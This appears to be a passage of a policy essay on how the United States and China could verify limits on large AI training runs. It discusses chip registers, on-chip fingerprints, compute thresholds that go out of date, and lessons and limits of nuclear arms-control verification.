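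A register shows only who could have trained a large model. Data centres' electricity records can narrow this down by ruling out small sites. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A run of 10^26 operations on these chips would therefore use about 97 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 10 gigawatt-hours can't have done the run. But a one-gigawatt site uses 97 gigawatt-hours in about four days of ordinary work, so its electricity use can't show whether it did.

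Inspectors could also look at how the chips work together. In a training run, thousands of chips usually calculate in step and exchange results after each round, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. Chips that answer users' questions mostly work in smaller groups. But an operator could disguise the pattern, for example by adding useless work.

On-chip reporting would provide the strongest evidence. Software built into the chip would periodically take a fingerprint of the weights in its memory and store that fingerprint where the owner could not alter it. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any weight changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The company would keep a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and saved copies of the model.

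Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the company to match each to a declared run. To check that the record was genuine, they would repeat a short part of the training, from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results. They could then add up the operations in the whole run. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one.

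### Which parts researchers have tested

| Part | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Recent Nvidia data centre chips can prove their identity and software to a remote computer | An owner with physical access may be able to forge the proof |
| Chip location | Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025 | It gives only a rough area |
| Checking a training record | Tests on small language models | Researchers have fooled some earlier methods |
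| Repeating part of a run | Exact repetition on different chips, for small models | Nobody has published a test on a frontier run |
| Tamper-proof fingerprints | Designs | They need the chip makers' help |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. The check could show that a chip registered in Singapore is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in.

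*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested ways to check records of how a model was trained, using models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The methods caught a wide range of known cheating strategies. But *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to forge records that an earlier method would accept, and nobody can be sure that a new method will resist attacks that have not been invented yet.

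Repeating a training run exactly is hard because different chips round numbers differently and the small errors grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results on different Nvidia chips by recording how some numbers were rounded. The largest language model they tested was also GPT-2.

Physical security looks like the weakest part. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called *TEE.fail*, which used less than $1,000 of equipment, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the secret keys that such proofs depend on. Chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will resist attackers who can open the machine. Such attackers are the main worry for a treaty, because a cheating government would own the machines and could take as long as it liked.

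*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes, fairly hopefully, that states could eventually combine several largely independent methods, including devices attached to the outside of chips and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. It adds that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

American export controls create a political obstacle too. If China holds smuggled American chips, Washington could use an accurate register to find and close the gaps in its controls. China would then have a reason to refuse a register even if it were willing to limit its training runs. The two governments might therefore have to settle what happens to smuggled chips before they could count them.

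### A threshold that goes out of date

Any rule about large training runs has to define "large". California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. But companies keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years.

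The table shows what this would mean for inspectors who choose at random from a register of 500,000 chips. It assumes that the hidden run lasts 90 days on H100 chips, and that every chip used in it is on the register and has kept a fingerprint.

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips needed | Power | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 45 |
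| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts | 280 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts | 1,700 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts | 10,000 |

Satellites can find a new 45-megawatt data centre quite easily, but a 1.3-megawatt one could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Faster chips would reduce these power requirements further. If verification took six years to build and the trend continued throughout, one H100 could by then do the job in about two months, though it would be rash to expect the trend to last that long. Detecting nuclear tests with seismometers does not get harder in this way, because a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much now as it did in 1958.

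The sixfold figure may overstate what a small group could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most in large runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower. A cheater with 900 chips might therefore need more than two years to match a model that takes 32,000 chips today.

Defenders of a compute threshold can also argue that it only needs to catch the first dangerous model. The first company to reach a new capability usually uses a great deal of compute, and others later match it with less. On this view, monitoring gives governments a year or two of warning, which is useful even if monitoring can't prevent the later models.

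Recent evidence weakens that argument, at least for a threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that limit would have missed these models when they first appeared, not just when others copied them. Some may also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although the law counts later rounds of training and Kaplan's figures may be calculated differently. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models, so a government that relied on public clues would probably have misclassified some of them.

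Governments could lower the threshold each year, but then the rule would soon cover universities and small companies. They could instead limit the total compute that a company or country uses for AI research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for that research, and total use is harder to hide than a single training run. But this limit would also restrict harmless research.

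Another option is to test what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. EconoTimes reports that Bessent put pre-release checks on the American agenda for November, although China's public summary did not mention them. Such tests would not go out of date as the compute needed to train capable models falls. But each country would have to let someone examine its best models or trust the other's results, and a foreign examiner would also learn how far ahead or behind the models' makers were.

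## Whether the Cold War record applies to AI

Most of what governments know about checking a rival's dangerous technology comes from nuclear weapons. Baker argues that much of this experience carries over to rules on large AI training runs, if the chips can record what they do. The main obstacles he expects are secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. He thinks each would be no worse than a problem that negotiators solved in some nuclear treaty, if two things are prepared first: an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and an incomplete early system that governments can extend later.

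Each of the nuclear examples is quite persuasive on its own. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. In New START inspections, the hosts opened the front of a missile but left soft covers over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be near or below that of nuclear safeguards.

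But an AI agreement would have to overcome all three obstacles at once. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being manageable, the chance that all three would be manageable is only 51 per cent. The chances are probably linked, since a government that badly wants an agreement will accept more cost and exposure, which makes political will matter even more.

### How good was the nuclear record?

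Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of the three families of nuclear treaty. Those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected them all. The sample is small, and a system that caught only 37 per cent of violations would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. Baker also concedes that the public would not know about a violation that stayed secret.

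The weaker systems did much worse. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the older safeguards missed secret work in six of them. In the seventh, North Korea, inspectors found that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but the country still built a bomb.

Inspectors also had a lot of help investigating what proved to be hidden nuclear sites in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran they relied mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq they had special powers after a war. Even with the stronger safeguards, proving that nothing is hidden takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under those safeguards had undeclared material or activities.

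Some of Baker's case has weakened since 2023. New START has expired, and inspectors have lost most of their access in Iran. Baker judges a verification system by whether it missed a violation, so neither event counts as a failure, but inspectors who cannot enter a country can detect little there. Researchers have tested parts of the first preparation on small AI models, and no two governments have begun the second. Baker's focus on very large training runs also looks less sound now that some leading models need less compute than outsiders assumed. Growing political attention to AI security helps his case. He thought states would tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but in 2026 it was on the agenda of three meetings between the American and Chinese presidents.

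### Daley's three warnings

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check them. Both could keep developing AI, and each would gain some warning of what the other was doing. Daley assumes that both countries want such an agreement and asks what could still go wrong.

Daley first warns of the transparency-security trade-off. To judge whether a run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. He therefore wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

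The second is that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory is complying might reveal how often it runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and hiring records. Governments also have to worry about what a rival's future AI could extract from data the rival stores today.

Daley's third warning is about deciding how much checking is enough, which is a political judgement. Opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable, as American opponents of a test ban did with underground cavities.

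Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, opponents use the doubts to demand more access, and the demand renews the fear of spying. The earlier example of hidden weapons and narrow inspections illustrates how this might happen. The agreement needed a 75 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but inspections that raised the chance above 85 per cent would reveal too much to the monitor.

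| Situation | Detection from own intelligence | Value of secrets exposed per ten points | Minimum detection | Maximum detection | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35% | 2 | 75% | 85% | Yes |
| Monitor gains better AI analysis | 45% | 3 | 75% | 78% | Barely |
| Domestic opponents then demand more certainty | 45% | 3 | 80% | 78% | No |
| Same demand, but filtering limits the secrets | 45% | 2 | 80% | 95% | Yes |

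In the second row, the monitor detects cheating better, yet there is less room for agreement. Different numbers could leave more room, so whether Daley is right depends on whether AI improves detection faster than it improves spying. The test ban talks are a partial counterexample to Daley's argument. As seismology improved, the White House asked for fewer inspections, although its domestic opponents behaved roughly as Daley describes.

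### Objections to the comparison

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), nuclear specialists LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first, as with nuclear weapons. American history partly supports this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all fissionable material in the country under government ownership, so Washington controlled what it would later negotiate about. But the same law barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy, so governing at home first can also hinder international cooperation.

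Panda and McKeon think verification is one of the few areas where the comparison helps, as long as people distinguish between two kinds. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification lets rivals check promises they have made to each other, and it has no general form. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need the second kind. This slightly weakens Baker's argument, because one of his main examples of a weak system that became strong is the IAEA's, which mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

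Others reject the comparison more completely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, says that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a "category error", because the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection partly undermines itself, because inspectors can count chips and factories, though not talent, and most proposals for AI verification begin with those two inputs.

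| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies | Harder |
| Finished product | Physical objects | Software that is easy to copy | Harder |
| Traces | Seismic waves, particles from enrichment | Electricity use, but nothing like particles | Harder |
| Supply of key inputs | Spread over many countries | A few makers of advanced chips | Easier |
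| Pace of change | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Main uses | Military, with some civilian power | Mostly civilian | Harder |
| Evidence of the danger | Hiroshima, then large tests | Smaller incidents and forecasts | Harder to get political support |

The table draws mainly on Baker's list and on *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz accept most of these differences but still choose the nuclear comparison, because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers checking each other. That is a good reason to study the record, but it doesn't show that the methods will work for AI.

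The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no single match. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment. AI that is dangerous but widely accessible looks more like genetic engineering. Vermeer is most wary of the encryption model, in which the United States tried to restrict the spread of software and failed.

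An AI system could move between these categories. While a company is training a model on thousands of chips, inspectors have something physical to monitor. If the company later publishes the weights, governments face much the same problem as they did with encryption software. Nuclear-style checks would therefore be most useful before a model is released.

Lonergan avoids much of this dispute by drawing on a different part of the Cold War record. She treats the American and Chinese steps of September 2026 as voluntary confidence-building measures, which can reduce the risk of accidental escalation while the two countries continue to compete. On that view, the relevant precedents are hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, and countries can adopt such measures before they work out how to count chips.

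In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest as a precedent the talks on military safety at sea that China and the United States began in 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI dialogue on the same model might also stop when relations are at their worst.

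### Can outsiders observe AI activity?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. Daley uses missiles and germ weapons to show that such checks depend on how easy a facility is to hide and how many uses it has. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, while a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. A big training cluster falls between the two because it is hard to hide but does many kinds of legitimate work.

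Sceptics can point out that observing a training run does not show whether the model will be dangerous. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable measurement to reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are not reliable enough for experts to agree on the result. Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities after training if its operator lets it use more compute on each problem.

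Governments could settle part of this with a blind trial. One team would hide training runs among ordinary work in a real data centre, and a team of inspectors would try to find them using only the evidence a treaty would allow. If the inspectors found 20 out of 20 hidden runs, they could be fairly confident of catching at least 86 per cent of similar ones. The trial would also have to include runs with no violation, to count false alarms. It could use rented chips and unimportant models, so no government would need to expose its best work. But it would show only whether inspectors can find large runs, and would not answer the sceptics' point about danger.

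### Monitoring that takes years and models that change in months

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years before its seismic network became part of a treaty. Daley admires this work but says that tools for AI are needed sooner, and suggests short cycles of testing and revision. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, it will have fallen 36-fold by the time a monitoring tool designed over two years is ready. Over a six-month cycle it falls about 2.4-fold, which a revised threshold could account for.

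Nuclear negotiators also had trouble with measures that went out of date. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, but both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads grew while the limit held. They took another seven years to sign a treaty that limited such missiles.

Baker's evidence suggests that an agreement's legal design can make it faster to revise. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA quickly began using powers it already had, such as environmental sampling. Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer. An AI agreement could let a technical committee lower the threshold without a new treaty. But a government may refuse to sign if a committee can later extend its obligations, and the negotiators of the early safeguards feared that flexible rules could also be used to weaken inspections.

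The best evidence would come from checking each year how many of the most capable new models a given threshold still covers. A threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some. Slow institutions might cope if a new threshold or a different measure lasted two or three years. But if every measure failed within months, the comparison with seismology would be of little use, however well the first version worked.

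### Private companies

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules, and that governments are unlikely to regain the control they have lost. In April 2026 their institute gathered more than 100 people from government, industry and research at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. Several leading AI companies have endorsed further meetings, and the next is due in April 2027.

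The genetic engineering record is mixed. Companies mostly followed the early guidelines, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, in violation of his country's rules and despite widespread warnings from scientists. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. Agreement within a profession evidently doesn't guarantee that every member will comply or that colleagues will report those who don't.

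The nuclear record is a more hopeful precedent, because IAEA inspectors regularly enter privately owned power plants. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered some of their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States and China might need a similar promise that competing AI companies would face equal burdens. Governments can also punish companies that lie to inspectors, and there are only a few frontier companies to watch.

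This disagreement depends on how much a government knows about its own companies. California's reporting law provides an early test, since auditors could compare each company's internal logs with what it told the state and measure the delay. If companies hide serious incidents or report them late, LaRoche and Panda are right that domestic governance must come first, because Washington can't give Beijing an accurate account of incidents it doesn't know about.

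### Whether a lead would be decisive

Daley's agreement on mutual warning makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into lasting dominance. The American nuclear monopoly, the obvious precedent, lasted four years and did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because there were few bombs at first. Vermeer thinks trying to keep sole control of frontier AI may prove just as unrealistic.

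An AI lead could be more valuable than that monopoly if the leader can use its AI to speed up further AI research and so widen the lead. A large enough lead could also let one country disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation, as Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*.

Suppose that lasting dominance is worth 100 to the winner and minus 100 to the loser, and that monitoring would prevent it by giving both sides warning. The warning is also worth 5 to each side because it avoids damaging surprises. A country that sees a 70 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 40 from a race that is certain to be decisive. It should accept monitoring only if it thinks the chance of a decisive race is below 12.5 per cent. If it saw a 55 per cent chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

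Two evenly matched countries would both accept an agreement, unless each wrongly believed it was well ahead. Exchanging some information could correct that mistake, which is one reason to build modest tools early. But if one country really was ahead, the exchange could confirm its lead and make it less willing to sign.

The evidence to watch is how long rivals take to match each new capability, and whether that delay grows as AI does more of the research. A shrinking delay would suggest that leads are temporary, as the nuclear monopoly was. But the leader might lose interest in an agreement before a growing delay became obvious.

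### How much access would reveal

Access that seems modest by nuclear standards could do far more damage to an AI company, because a model can be copied. A Soviet officer who saw an American missile could not take it home, but a model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and whoever copies it has nearly the whole product. Uppsala University (2026) concludes that reporting duties and agreed triggers for closer checks could transfer from arms control to AI, while deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to implement and justify.

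Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors would not need the weights, because they could compare fingerprints or receive only a confirmation that a run stayed within the rules. There is also some precedent for trusting an institution with secrets. According to a 1998 IAEA report that Baker quotes, no government had ever made a substantiated complaint that the agency had leaked its safeguards information. But the agency was describing its own conduct, and American intelligence exploited a different set of inspections in Iraq.

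Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which falls well short of showing that a whole system would be safe from a hostile government. A better test would give skilled analysts a year of the data a treaty would produce, along with satellite pictures and other public information, and ask them to work out a laboratory's plans, with the laboratory scoring their answers. If the analysts were no more accurate than they were with public information alone, the fear of inspection would be hard to defend. If they were much more accurate, engineers would have to reduce the leaks before governments could reasonably accept the system, and repeat the test as AI analysis improved.
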